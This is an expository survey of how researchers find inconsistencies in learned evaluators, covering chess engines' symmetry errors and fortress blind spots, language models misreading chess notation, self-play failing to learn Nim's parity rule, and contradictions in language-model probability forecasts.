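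Random sampling estimates how often an ordinary user would come across an error, but a deliberate search can find errors more efficiently. The researchers searched with a genetic algorithm, which starts from 1,000 random pawnless positions and scores each by how much Leela's evaluation changes when the board is rotated 180 degrees. It keeps high-scoring positions, swaps pieces between pairs of them, and makes small random changes such as moving a piece. It repeats these steps for up to 20 generations, then starts again, until it has tested 50,000 positions.

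When Leela searched 1,600 nodes, 0.01% of randomly sampled positions had a difference above 0.75. The guided search raised this to 0.09%, and two repeat runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%. It needed only Leela's outputs, not the network's weights. Developers who measure an error rate on random positions will therefore underestimate how many large errors an opponent or an optimising program could find. However, the positions the search found are artificial, and an opponent would still have to reach one in a real game.

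### The dispute over Stockfish

Stockfish, the strongest chess engine for most of the past decade, searches differently from Leela. It looks ahead to a set depth, counted in half-moves, and evaluates the positions it reaches with a small, fast neural network. It then works backwards, assuming each player picks the best option. To save time, it skips lines that cannot affect its choice and looks less deeply into those that seem unpromising. It reports its evaluation in pawns from White's point of view, so +1.00 means White has an advantage worth about one pawn. A centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn.

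Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) tested Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions with rules much like those above and found violations of every rule. They concluded that their tool identifies issues in the best chess engine. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues reran the experiment in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025) and got nearly the same numbers. With the sides swapped, 31% of pairs failed under a strict tolerance of 10 centipawns or a 5% relative difference. About 10% still failed under a loose tolerance of 100 centipawns or 50%.

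But Martin and colleagues doubted that these failures mattered. In the original experiment, the engine searched only to depth 10, or five moves by each player, and many of the positions were randomly generated or came from checkmate problems. Four titled players told Martin's team that depth 10 is too shallow for any use, and some said they use depth 25 or 30.

Deeper search alone did not remove the failures. On the original positions, the failure rate for swapped sides averaged about 7 percentage points higher at depths 15 and 20 than at depth 10, which the researchers had not expected. The rate fell when they searched positions from real games to depth 20. They also collected 21,000 positions from games on the website Lichess and reflected them left to right. Averaged over all tolerances, 3.4% of these pairs failed at depth 20, and almost none did once the tolerance exceeded 30 centipawns.

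One example comes from a game by Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. At depth 20, Stockfish gave the position +0.66, a slight advantage for White. With the sides swapped it should have given −0.66, but it gave −2.17, a decisive advantage for Black. Both evaluations favour the same player but differ on whether that player is slightly better or winning. They agreed to within 25 centipawns or 25% at depths 19 and 21, disagreed at depths 22 and 24, and agreed at every depth from 25 to 30, where the test ended.

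The researchers looked for the cause in Stockfish's source code. Before it searches, the engine lists the legal moves in an order that depends on their squares, so reflecting the board changes the order. The textbook method of skipping irrelevant lines gives the same value whatever the order, but Stockfish also uses shortcuts that depend on which moves it has already examined. A different order can therefore lead it to explore different lines and report a different value.

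To test this, Martin and colleagues modified Stockfish so that it listed the moves of a position and its mirror image in matching order. Among positions that had a difference, this eliminated it at depth 10 in 95% of the random ones and 64% of those from Lichess. They concluded that the discrepancies are "a feature, not a bug". Any starting order is arbitrary, and forcing the orders to match would slow the engine down without making it stronger.

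Their evidence for this explanation is much weaker at depth 20, where matching the order removed only 10% of the differences in random positions and 5% in Lichess positions. If differences of up to 0.4 pawns count as agreement, matching the order removed about half of the disagreements. The largest remaining contradictions are cases in which Stockfish found a forced checkmate in one version but not the other. This happened in more than 3% of random positions and 0.4% of Lichess positions. Matching the order fixed around half of these cases, and the researchers could not explain the rest.

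### Errors of the network and errors of a search that stops too early

Both sides of this dispute can be right because they define a fault differently. Stockfish's developers mean something they could repair to make the engine play better, and by that definition Martin and colleagues have a good case. But someone who reads −2.17 and concludes that the game is decided has still been misled.

The reason matters for predicting where else such errors will occur. If an engine stops searching before it reaches the decisive line, its evaluation depends on where it stopped. These errors can appear and disappear as the search deepens, as in Carlsen's game, and the positions need not have anything in common. *Chess AI* (2021) gives an extreme case, a composed puzzle in which White can force checkmate in 30 half-moves. At depth 30, Stockfish 14 rated the position 2.84 pawns better for Black, and it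 found the checkmate only at around depth 37. A depth-30 search nominally reaches the checkmate, but Stockfish's shortcuts had cut off the line that leads there.

An error of the network itself, such as KataGo's misjudgment of rings, can survive a much deeper search.

Fluri and colleagues' results for Stockfish also suggest that the search causes inconsistency. To match Leela's strength, the neural-network version had to search about 81,000 nodes, and the older version with handwritten rules had to search 4.1 million. With that much search, the rule-based version was more consistent, even though it judges individual positions less well. When it was limited to 81,000 nodes, its share of pawnless positions with a difference above 0.5 rose from 0.4% to 6.9%, compared with 1.8% for the network version. For swapped sides, it rose from 0.2% to 1.0%. Handwritten rules presumably treat White and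 Black alike, so the search is the most likely source of the differences for swapped sides.

In Leela, more of the inconsistency probably comes from the network. Without search, its evaluation changed by more than 0.5 after its own recommended move in 3.2% of positions, and truncated search cannot explain those changes. Fluri and colleagues did not report the rotation check without search, which would have isolated the network's share of the rotation errors. Martin and colleagues did not test Leela, and only part of their criticism applies to it. The rotated positions were random, but the other three checks used positions from master games and enough search for Leela to play at a superhuman level.

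### Fortresses

Chess engines also make errors of a kind that people can recognise, such as misjudging fortresses. In a fortress, one side is far behind in material but the other side cannot break through, so the game is a draw. Human players often see this from the shape of the position. An engine's search finds a large material advantage at the end of every line and nothing to show that it will never lead to a win. The rules end such a game after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but that is 100 half-moves away, and the count restarts whenever one side gives up a piece or pushes a pawn.

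The mathematician Roger Penrose proposed positions of this kind to study how human thinking differs from a computer's. In one, White has a king and five pawns against a king, a knight, three bishops and five pawns. Black's knight and two bishops are stuck behind their own pawns. The third bishop can only move on light squares, so it can never attack White's pawns, which all stand on dark ones. White draws by moving the king back and forth in the corner.

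*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) collected 53 such positions, including Penrose's, variations on them and other fortresses. It counted a position as solved if an engine's value after search was within 0.25 of the correct one, where a loss is 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1. A quickly trained version of AlphaZero solved 3.6% of them, but it is much weaker than the full version, so this figure exaggerates the problem for the strongest engines. A fully trained AlphaZero solved 45% with 100 million simulations per position, and Stockfish 15 solved 57% with 20 minutes per position. These are still poor results for engines that play far better than the people who can solve most of these puzzles.

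Search did not reliably correct the quickly trained network. In the three-bishop position, the network rated both of White's legal moves as winning for White, and search corrected this to a draw. In Penrose's original puzzle, search changed the network's prediction from a win for White to a loss for White, although White can draw.

To find out why AlphaZero failed, Zahavy and colleagues changed its training. They started half of its self-play games from the 53 positions or from 15 other hard puzzles, without giving it the solutions. It then solved 96% of the 53 positions. This shows that the network can represent the correct values and that it had not learned them from ordinary self-play.

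When the researchers trained AlphaZero on 36 of the positions, chosen at random, it solved 15 of the other 17. But those 17 included variations of positions it had practised, so the result does not show that it learned what a fortress is. When they left out Penrose's original puzzle and all its variations, AlphaZero solved only 2 of the 17 positions it had not seen. The samples are small, but the pattern resembles the one from training KataGo on rings. In both cases, training fixed the examples and close variations of them, but most of the error remained in versions that looked different.

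The same study bears on the idea that self-play causes blind spots because a program plays only opponents that share its habits. Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of ten AlphaZero players, rewarding nine for playing differently from their teammates. Using the whole team raised the share of solved positions from 45% to 50%, or to 55% if a position counts as solved when any member solves it. Variety in training helped, but the team still failed on nearly half of the positions. The players also shared one network, so this is not a full test of training against independent opponents.

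Not all AlphaZero-type engines are blind to fortresses. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela, using a transformer network, built a fortress from a lost position and drew against Stockfish. Stockfish evaluated one position from this game at +7 after searching 11 billion nodes. Its evaluation stayed above +3, roughly a 99% chance of winning, for more than 100 moves. A larger transformer that Monroe and Chalmers trained on self-play games gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8%. Without any search, it estimated the chance of a draw at 76%.

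This is a single position, chosen because the transformer does well on it, but it shows that a network trained on self-play games can recognise at least one fortress that Stockfish misses. AlphaZero and Stockfish may also fail on fortresses for different reasons. Such positions were rare or absent in AlphaZero's training, while Stockfish's failures may have more to do with a search that cannot reach the end of the game.

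Fortresses fit the definition of a blind spot better than any other error in this section. They have a recognisable feature, and Stockfish's evaluations in the game against Leela were confident but wrong for a long time. Exploiting them usually gains less than a ring attack does in Go, because a fortress only saves a draw. The error does more harm when the engine itself needs the fortress. ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* describes a position in which White, already far behind, must sacrifice a bishop and then push a series of pawns to lock the board. Humans can find this draw, but computers play a different move and lose.

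The weakness may persist because it does so little harm in ordinary games. In a discussion of the forum post *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, one commenter argued that a version of Stockfish that recognises fortresses would not be hard to make, but would be slightly weaker overall. This is only an informed guess, but it fits the fact that people choose between versions of an engine by how many games they win.

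### Language models as chess evaluators

General-purpose language models can also evaluate a chess position given as text, so researchers can run the same kind of check on a very different learned evaluator. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek Chat and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Turbo. The models received each position in the standard notation for chess programs, a line of text that lists the pieces row by row from Black's side to White's. They had to answer with an evaluation in centipawns, or decline if the position was illegal.

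For the rotation check, the researchers rotated 500 pawnless positions by 180 degrees. They counted each original and its rotated version as a consistent pair if the two evaluations were within 300 centipawns of each other, about the value of a knight or bishop. Even with this generous threshold, the best model was consistent on only 10.6% of pairs and the worst on 1.6%.

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.1 gave ordinary scores to both positions in 366 pairs, but in 352 of those the scores were more than 300 centipawns apart. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini often reported a forced checkmate in at least one of the two positions, although Stockfish had found none at depth 10. In most pairs, Grok and Kimi gave no answer for at least one position. The percentages depend heavily on how checkmate claims and missing answers are counted. Grok was consistent in 10.6% of all 500 pairs, the highest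 share of any model, but it gave two ordinary scores in only 104 pairs and was consistent in about half of those.

Many of the failures began when the models misread the board, before they evaluated the position. The six models declined to evaluate rotated positions 1,367 times, compared with 355 times for the same positions before rotation. In 818 of these answers, they claimed one side had more than one king, although every position had one king of each colour. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) likewise notes that language models' chess errors often involve misunderstanding the board or the rules.

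Hu and colleagues suggest that the models learned the notation from records of normal games, in which Black's pieces tend to appear at the start of the text and White's at the end. A 180-degree rotation reverses this order. A left-right reflection keeps each piece in its row, and the models were much more consistent on reflected positions. GPT-5.1, for example, was consistent on 73% of reflected pairs and under 3% of rotated ones. The two sets used different positions, so the transformation may not account for the whole gap.

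Leela cannot make this mistake, because its network receives the exact square of every piece. So although Leela and the language models all fail a rotation check, that is weak evidence of a shared cause. In both cases the input may be unlike the system's training data, but the same could be said of most errors by most learned evaluators. For the language models, the text seems to have been at least part of what was unfamiliar.

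The test has other weaknesses. In 223 of the 500 pairs, the original position allowed castling and the rotated one did not, so the two were not strictly equivalent. The researchers limited this problem by keeping only pairs that Stockfish had evaluated within 80 centipawns of each other. They also asked each question only once, so they could not measure how much a model's answers to the same question vary. Some of Kimi's answers were missing because of the provider's rate limits.

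None of these language models is a strong chess evaluator. On untransformed positions, their evaluations differed from Stockfish's by an average of between 330 centipawns (Claude) and 736 centipawns (Grok). A model that is often wrong by the value of a knight or more will contradict itself for many reasons, so these contradictions mostly confirm that the models are weak at this task. Leela's contradictions are informative because they are rare exceptions in a system that is nearly always right. Except under rotation, the language models with larger errors against Stockfish were also generally less consistent.

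Only one of the six models, Gemini, wrote out its reasoning before answering. It was the best at rejecting illegal positions (96% of them), but it still failed the rotation check, and its evaluations were the second least accurate. Reasoning might help, since a model could list the pieces and count the kings, but Gemini differs from the others in too many ways for this comparison to show what reasoning does. Hu and colleagues point out that testing this would require running the same model with and without reasoning. The answers also date from late 2025, and newer models may read the notation better.

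*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) trains language models to write an estimated win rate for each candidate move before choosing one. A tester can then count how often the model picks the move it rated highest, without knowing which move is best. If the model picks a different move, its stated reasoning did not determine the choice.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tested symmetry in a much simpler game, played on a three-by-three board. Researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with reinforcement learning and then showed it pairs of boards that were rotations or reflections of each other. When each board has a single best move, a model that uses the symmetry must always choose matching moves, but the trained model fell far short of that. It did no worse on boards that were absent from training in every rotation and reflection than on boards it had trained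 on, so unfamiliar boards cannot be the whole explanation. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model is far smaller than the leading models, and the result may not hold for them.

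## Nim: self-play that misses a simple winning rule

Nobody can compute the true value of most chess or Go positions, so researchers must find an engine's errors indirectly, through contradictions or lost games. In Nim, a much simpler game, a simple rule gives the right move in every position. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) used AlphaZero's training method to train programs to play Nim. The programs did not learn the rule, and they did worse as the number of heaps grew.

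### The winning rule

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from a single heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

To see who is winning, write the size of each heap in binary and add the columns without carrying. A column adds up to 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s, and to 0 otherwise. The result is the nim-sum. If it is zero, the player to move loses against perfect play, and if it is anything else, the player to move can win. With heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3, every column contains two 1s, so the player to move is losing:

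| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001 in binary. The eights column contains one 1, the fours and twos columns contain two each, and the ones column contains five, so the nim-sum is 1001, or nine. The player to move wins by removing the whole heap of nine, because the other four heaps have a nim-sum of zero. No other move wins, since only the nine has a 1 in the eights column.

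The rule works because a move changes exactly one heap. If the nim-sum is zero, any move therefore makes it nonzero. If it is nonzero, some heap has a 1 in the leftmost column with an odd number of 1s, and the player can reduce that heap to the size that gives every column an even number of 1s. A player who does this every turn leaves the opponent a nim-sum of zero, which the opponent's move must make nonzero. Since an empty board has a nim-sum of zero, the opponent can never empty it, and the player takes the last counter.

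Suppose we cover the largest heap partway through a game on this board. It could hold anything from zero to nine counters, and the other four heaps have a nim-sum between 0 and 7. The player to move is losing only if the size of the covered heap equals that nim-sum. If all ten sizes are equally likely, the chance of this is one in ten whatever the other heaps hold, so we learn nothing about who is winning by looking at them. This requires the covered heap to be large enough to match any nim-sum of the others, and covering the smallest heap hides less. In chess or Go, a player who can see most of the board can usually make a good guess about who is winning.

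### Why networks struggle to learn it

Each digit of the nim-sum is a parity function of the bits in its column. It is 1 if the number of 1s in that column is odd and 0 if it is even, so changing any one bit flips the digit.

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps that reduce its error. On most tasks, a partly correct rule makes fewer errors than guessing, and training can improve it from there. But a rule that counts 19 of the 20 digits in a random string predicts the parity no better than a coin toss, so training gets almost no signal that the rule is nearly right. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that a standard form of this training fails on every parity function above a minimum size, for networks with one hidden layer.

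Self-play also produces wrong labels, because it labels every position by who went on to win the game. Zhou and Riis (2023) tested the effect of wrong labels in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels*. They trained an LSTM, a network that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read, to detect whether a string contained an odd number of 1s. To imitate self-play, they started with some wrong labels and reduced their share as the network improved. The network learned the function for strings of 20 symbols even when 45% of the labels started out wrong, but for strings of 100 symbols it failed when the starting share was above 5%. In real self-play, wrong labels may also cluster in the positions that the program misplays, which this experiment did not imitate.

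### Five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis's Nim programs combined an LSTM with AlphaZero's tree search, using 50 to 100 simulations per move. The smallest board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The next board added a heap of 11, and the largest also added a heap of 13. The network received a 1 for each counter on the board, a 0 for each counter taken, and a −1 between heaps. It therefore also had to learn something equivalent to converting the heap sizes to binary.

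| Heaps | Possible positions | Policy network's preferred move | Value network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | right far more often than chance | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | closer to chance | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about chance | about 50% |

A program that always answered "win" would also score 90%, because the player to move is losing in exactly one in ten of the five-heap positions, as the covered-heap argument shows. For the larger boards, the researchers tested 10,000 randomly sampled positions. If they sampled all positions evenly, always answering "win" would score about 92.5% with six heaps and 94% with seven, much better than the value networks did. With seven heaps, the network's evaluations of the moves from the starting position were close to zero, so whether it predicted a win or a loss was probably close to arbitrary.

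### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, and an expert if it finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. A champion can steer the game towards positions it knows, so it may still play badly in others.

They give the example of a board with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. Every later move removes a whole heap, so the first player wins however play continues. A champion needs to memorise only this opening move. An expert must also know what to do if, for example, the heap of two and 57 single counters remain. Because 57 is odd, the right move is to take one counter from the larger heap; with 56, it would be to take both. Self-play gives a program little practice with such positions,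 since good players never reach them.

By this definition KataGo is not even a champion, because the attack on its rings beats it from an empty board. The Nim programs' ratings against their own earlier versions rose quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six, and with seven they stalled after about 420 rounds of training. Zhou and Riis treat these ratings as a measure of champion strength, but a program that beats its earlier versions might still lose to someone who knows the rule.

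Their analysis of single positions is more informative. On the five-heap board, the policy network gave the winning first move a probability of 97.9%. But when the heaps were 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to taking eight counters from the heap of nine, which loses. The winning move is to take seven. The value network correctly rated the position after taking eight as bad, but the search did not find the winning move even after 4 million simulations. In 65,536 simulations, it tried that move only once. An accurate evaluation on that try would have drawn the search back to the move, so the value network almost certainly misjudged the resulting position too.

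With six heaps, the program again identified a winning first move. In another six-heap position, the four moves the policy network rated highest all lost, but the search found the right one within 65,536 simulations. With seven heaps, the program did not single out a winning first move. The policy network gave all the moves similar probabilities, and after more than 4 million simulations, one of the three winning moves had received 1.15% of the visits. The seven-heap program was neither a champion nor an expert. Its errors are not blind spots as defined earlier, because it did not make them with high confidence.

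### Testing self-play without a network

These failures could occur because self-play produces poor data or because the network cannot learn the rule from the data it gets. To find out which, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table that stored a separate policy and value for each position, and kept the rest of the training the same. On five heaps, the table's preferred move was right in about 80% of positions, roughly twice the network's share. Self-play therefore supplied enough information to choose the right move in most positions, but the network failed to use much of it.

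The table's value estimates were no more accurate than the network's, but this comparison is not very informative because neither did better than always answering "win". The table also doesn't solve the problem on large boards, because it has no information about positions not visited in training.

In another control, Zhou and Riis kept the network but changed the game. One player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other only from those of 3 and 7. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, so that one's own supply lasts longer. The policy network learned this within ten rounds of training. The result makes a basic fault in the program unlikely, but it is weak evidence that parity caused the original failure, because taking one counter is right in every position of the new game and the network could learn to do so using almost no information about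 the board. Both controls also used only five heaps, so they do not directly explain the collapse at seven heaps.

### Networks that do learn the rule

A network can represent the winning rule, although Zhou and Riis call the difficulty a "representational bottleneck". *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network whose weights the researchers calculated rather than trained. In Nim with three heaps of up to seven counters, it never loses from any of the 448 winning positions. The difficulty is finding such weights through training.

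Before Zhou and Riis's work, the logician Harvey Friedman asked in *AI Challenge* (2017) whether a computer could learn to play Nim perfectly without being given the strategy. In *NIM/Deep Learning* (2017), he then published a reply from the deep-learning researcher John Schulman, who had trained networks to compute the nim-sum of up to ten heaps. These networks received heap sizes in binary and learned from correct answers. Schulman expected self-play to need a huge number of games but saw no fundamental reason why it would fail.

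Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, tested a harder case with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters each. He trained networks on heap sizes written in binary, using examples labelled with every winning move. A network given only the current board chose a winning move in about 8% of test positions. It failed despite perfect labels, so noise in self-play cannot be the only obstacle.

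A second network, which also saw the board before the opponent's last move, chose a winning move in 99.998% of positions. In these examples, the earlier board always had a nim-sum of zero, so the network only had to undo the effect of one change. For example, heaps of 3, 5 and 6 have a nim-sum of zero. If the opponent reduces the 5 to 4, only the ones digit of the binary nim-sum flips, and reducing the 3 to 2 flips it back. Even with the earlier board, training stalled for a while at 54% accuracy, with nearly all the remaining mistakes in the ones digit. This was a single training run, and nobody has shown that self-play would discover the method.

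Language models can also get around the problem by writing out intermediate results. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that a transformer can learn the parity of a subset of its inputs in a single update if training supervises every intermediate step. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a similar advantage for the parity of all the inputs.

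### Nim-like positions in chess

Zhou and Riis also looked for the problem in Leela. They built a chess position in which the choice of pawn move decides the game, much as in Nim with heaps of three and two. Leela's policy network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning one 20.7%. But its value network gave White a 90.3% chance of winning after the winning move and 18.4% after the losing one, and the search corrected the choice after a few nodes.

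In another position, White could force checkmate in two moves by sacrificing the queen. The policy network gave the sacrifice a probability of 16% and a knight move 61%, which fits what Sandmann and colleagues found about sacrifices. Search corrected this too, within 15 nodes. But in a position from a game against Stockfish, where White could force checkmate in five moves, Leela had not found the checkmate after searching more than a million nodes.

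These examples confirm that Leela's policy network can steer its search away from a winning move. They are weak evidence that parity is a problem in chess, because only the constructed position resembles Nim, and the value network evaluated that position correctly.

### Where the same difficulty should appear

None of the Nim programs was superhuman, since anyone who knows the rule can play perfectly on all three boards, so their failures don't explain why much stronger engines have blind spots. But the proposed cause predicts that other evaluators should have the same difficulty when the answer depends on the exact combination of many inputs and knowing most of them gives no hint of it.

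Other impartial games, in which both players have the same moves available, are the clearest candidates for the same blind spot. If the last player to move wins, every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap. When a game splits into independent parts, a player has to combine their values with a nim-sum. In Sprouts, a pen-and-paper game of joining dots, players can build a position equivalent to any number of Nim heaps of three counters. Outside games, a network would face a similar problem if it had to tell at a glance whether a long string of digits contains an odd number of 1s, a check that computers use to detect transmission errors.

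Transformers should have this difficulty too when they answer without intermediate steps. According to *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), a transformer needs finely tuned weights to fit a function that depends on every input, and small changes to those weights ruin the fit. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) found that transformers still favour less sensitive functions after training.

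Most evaluators outside games have easier inputs, because a single piece of evidence is informative on its own. A forecaster can learn something about an election from one poll, and a criminal record changes the estimated risk that a defendant will reoffend. The Nim experiments give no reason to expect errors there. They don't explain KataGo's misjudgment of rings either. A network that cannot compute parity misses small changes that reverse the result, whereas KataGo's evaluation swung when one stone changed colour and the result stayed the same.

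## Forecasting: language models whose probabilities contradict each other

Forecasting has no equivalent of the rule that immediately gives the right move in Nim, so nobody can check a model's forecast about 2040 until then. Testing a model on past events is quicker, but its training data may include the outcomes. Its answers can, however, be checked against the rules of probability as soon as it gives them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) provides 3,000 sets of related questions about events up to 2028, which anyone can already use to look for contradictions.

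### GPT-4 in 2023

Fluri and colleagues tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the method they had used on chess engines. To reduce noise, they asked each question at least three times and took the median answer.

The simplest checks were that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and that four wordings of the same question must get the same answer. Another check used forecasts of quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the men's 100-metre record by 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The last check used Bayes' rule. The chance that events A and B both happen equals the chance of A times the chance of B if A happens, and also the chance of B times the chance of A if B happens, so the two products must match.

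The table shows how often each model broke these rules by a wide margin.

| Check | Sets of questions | What counted as a strong violation | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | the sum misses 100% by over 20 points | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | two wordings differ by over 20 points | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonic series | 50 | rank correlation with the correct order is below 0.6 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
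| Bayes' rule | 51 | the two products differ by over 4 points | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The Bayes' rule check looks much harder than the others, but it was also stricter. Suppose a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning the presidency and a 60% chance of winning the popular vote if it wins the presidency. That implies a 30% chance of winning both. Suppose the model also gives the party a 40% chance of winning the popular vote and a 65% chance of winning the presidency if it wins the popular vote. That implies a 26% chance of winning both. Any gap larger than these 4 points counted as a strong violation, whereas the probabilities of an event and its negation could add up to 80% or 120% and still pass.

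Some of GPT-3.5's failures were reading errors, like those of the language models that misread chessboards. It sometimes overlooked the word "not", or reasoned correctly and then reported the probability of the opposite event. GPT-4 did not have this problem.

When the wording was kept the same to control for randomness, GPT-3.5's answers differed by more than 20 points in 6% of cases, compared with about 30% when the wording varied. Fluri and colleagues reported this control only for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 failed the paraphrase check less often, and randomness could account for a larger share of its failures.

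### A repair that worked on one rule

Fluri and colleagues then tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by telling it to begin each answer with the opposite question and to make sure that its two probabilities added up to 100%. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and Bayes' rule violations from 58.8% to 68.6%.

These increases are only five more failures on each check. When the researchers used a setting that makes the model's answers more random, the same instructions reduced paraphrase violations from 14.4% to 9.6% and Bayes' rule violations from 74.5% to 62.7%. So there is only weak evidence that the repair worsened results on other checks, but it did not reliably improve them either. Similarly, KataGo's defences stopped the attacks they targeted but not new variants.

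Instructing GPT-4 to reduce each question to a short standard version and answer that version did not make its forecasts more consistent across paraphrases. GPT-4 did not always reduce paraphrases to the same version, and its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 14.4%.

### Contradictions as guaranteed profit

Each of these checks had its own scale, so there was no good way to add up the results. Paleka and colleagues replaced the scales with one measure, based on how much money a trader could make from a set of contradictory forecasts.

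We can treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. If a forecaster gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, a trader can sell the forecaster one ticket on each for a total of $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the trader keeps 10 cents whatever happens.

If prices were fixed, the trader could repeat this for unlimited profit. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume a market in which trading moves the price. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to q earns ln q − ln p dollars if the event happens and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) dollars if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss.

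Suppose a model gives 70% to one wording of a question and 40% to another. The trader moves both prices to 55.5%. If the event happens, the trader loses about 23 cents on the wording that started at 70% and gains about 33 cents on the other. If it doesn't happen, the trader gains about 39 cents on the first and loses about 30 on the second. The net profit is 9.5 cents either way, and no other pair of prices guarantees more. This guaranteed profit measures the inconsistency, and it is zero when the forecasts agree.

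Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as a failure if the guaranteed profit is at least one cent, which is roughly the profit from forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite. The measure penalises contradictions more when they involve probabilities near 0 or 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also have a sum 10 points away from 100%, but the guaranteed profit is more than five times as large. The heavier penalty makes sense because the difference between 1% and 11% matters more to most decisions than the difference between 50% and 60%.

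### Do more consistent models forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues needed questions with known answers to test whether consistency correlates with accuracy. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. They then used GPT-4o to write related questions for ten consistency checks. They tested 15 set-ups of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, some of which wrote out their reasoning before answering.

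They measured accuracy with the Brier score, on which a perfect forecaster gets 0 and one who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The table shows how strongly guaranteed profit correlated with the Brier score across the set-ups. A positive number means that less consistent models were also less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A × chance of B if A = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
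| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Limits on the chance of A or B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The combined correlations are moderate. Correlations were higher (0.85 and 0.66) with another measure of inconsistency, which expresses each violation in standard deviations. Part of the correlation exists because better models do better at most things. But error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated less with the Brier score (0.55 and 0.38), so the consistency checks seem to measure something more specific to forecasting.

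The 0.92 correlation is less impressive than it looks because it is the highest of 40 (ten checks, two question sets and two measures) and comes from at most 15 set-ups, several of which share a model. The researchers also left out set-ups with Brier scores worse than 0.25. Still, the conditional-probability rule did well on both question sets, which makes it the best candidate for predicting accuracy. Negation, the easiest rule to test, gave contradictory results.

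All the set-ups were inconsistent. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting sites.

### Removing the contradictions

The trader's final prices are consistent with each other, so they could also serve as corrected forecasts. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster on this idea. It takes a question, writes a related one, asks GPT-4o-mini both, and reports the trader's final price for the original question.

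Forecasts can still contradict each other after one correction. If three successive rewordings of a question get 50%, 60% and 70%, the forecaster corrects the first against the second, giving about 55%, and the second against the third, giving about 65%, so the two corrected forecasts still differ by about 10 points. The researchers therefore repeated the correction up to four times. They estimated that four rounds with all ten checks would cost about $2,500 per question, so they tried only a few combinations. The table shows the results after four rounds on the news questions.

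| Rule used for the correction | Average guaranteed profit, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Chance of A = weighted average of its chances with and without B | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation reduced failures on the negation check from 43% to 9%. But failures on the check that compares A and B separately with both together rose from 20% to 65%, and the forecasts became less accurate. The paraphrase and weighted-average corrections improved accuracy slightly, perhaps because combining several forecasts of the same event averages out some of the error. Paleka and colleagues concluded that removing contradictions does not reliably improve accuracy. They tested only one fairly weak model, so stronger models might respond differently.

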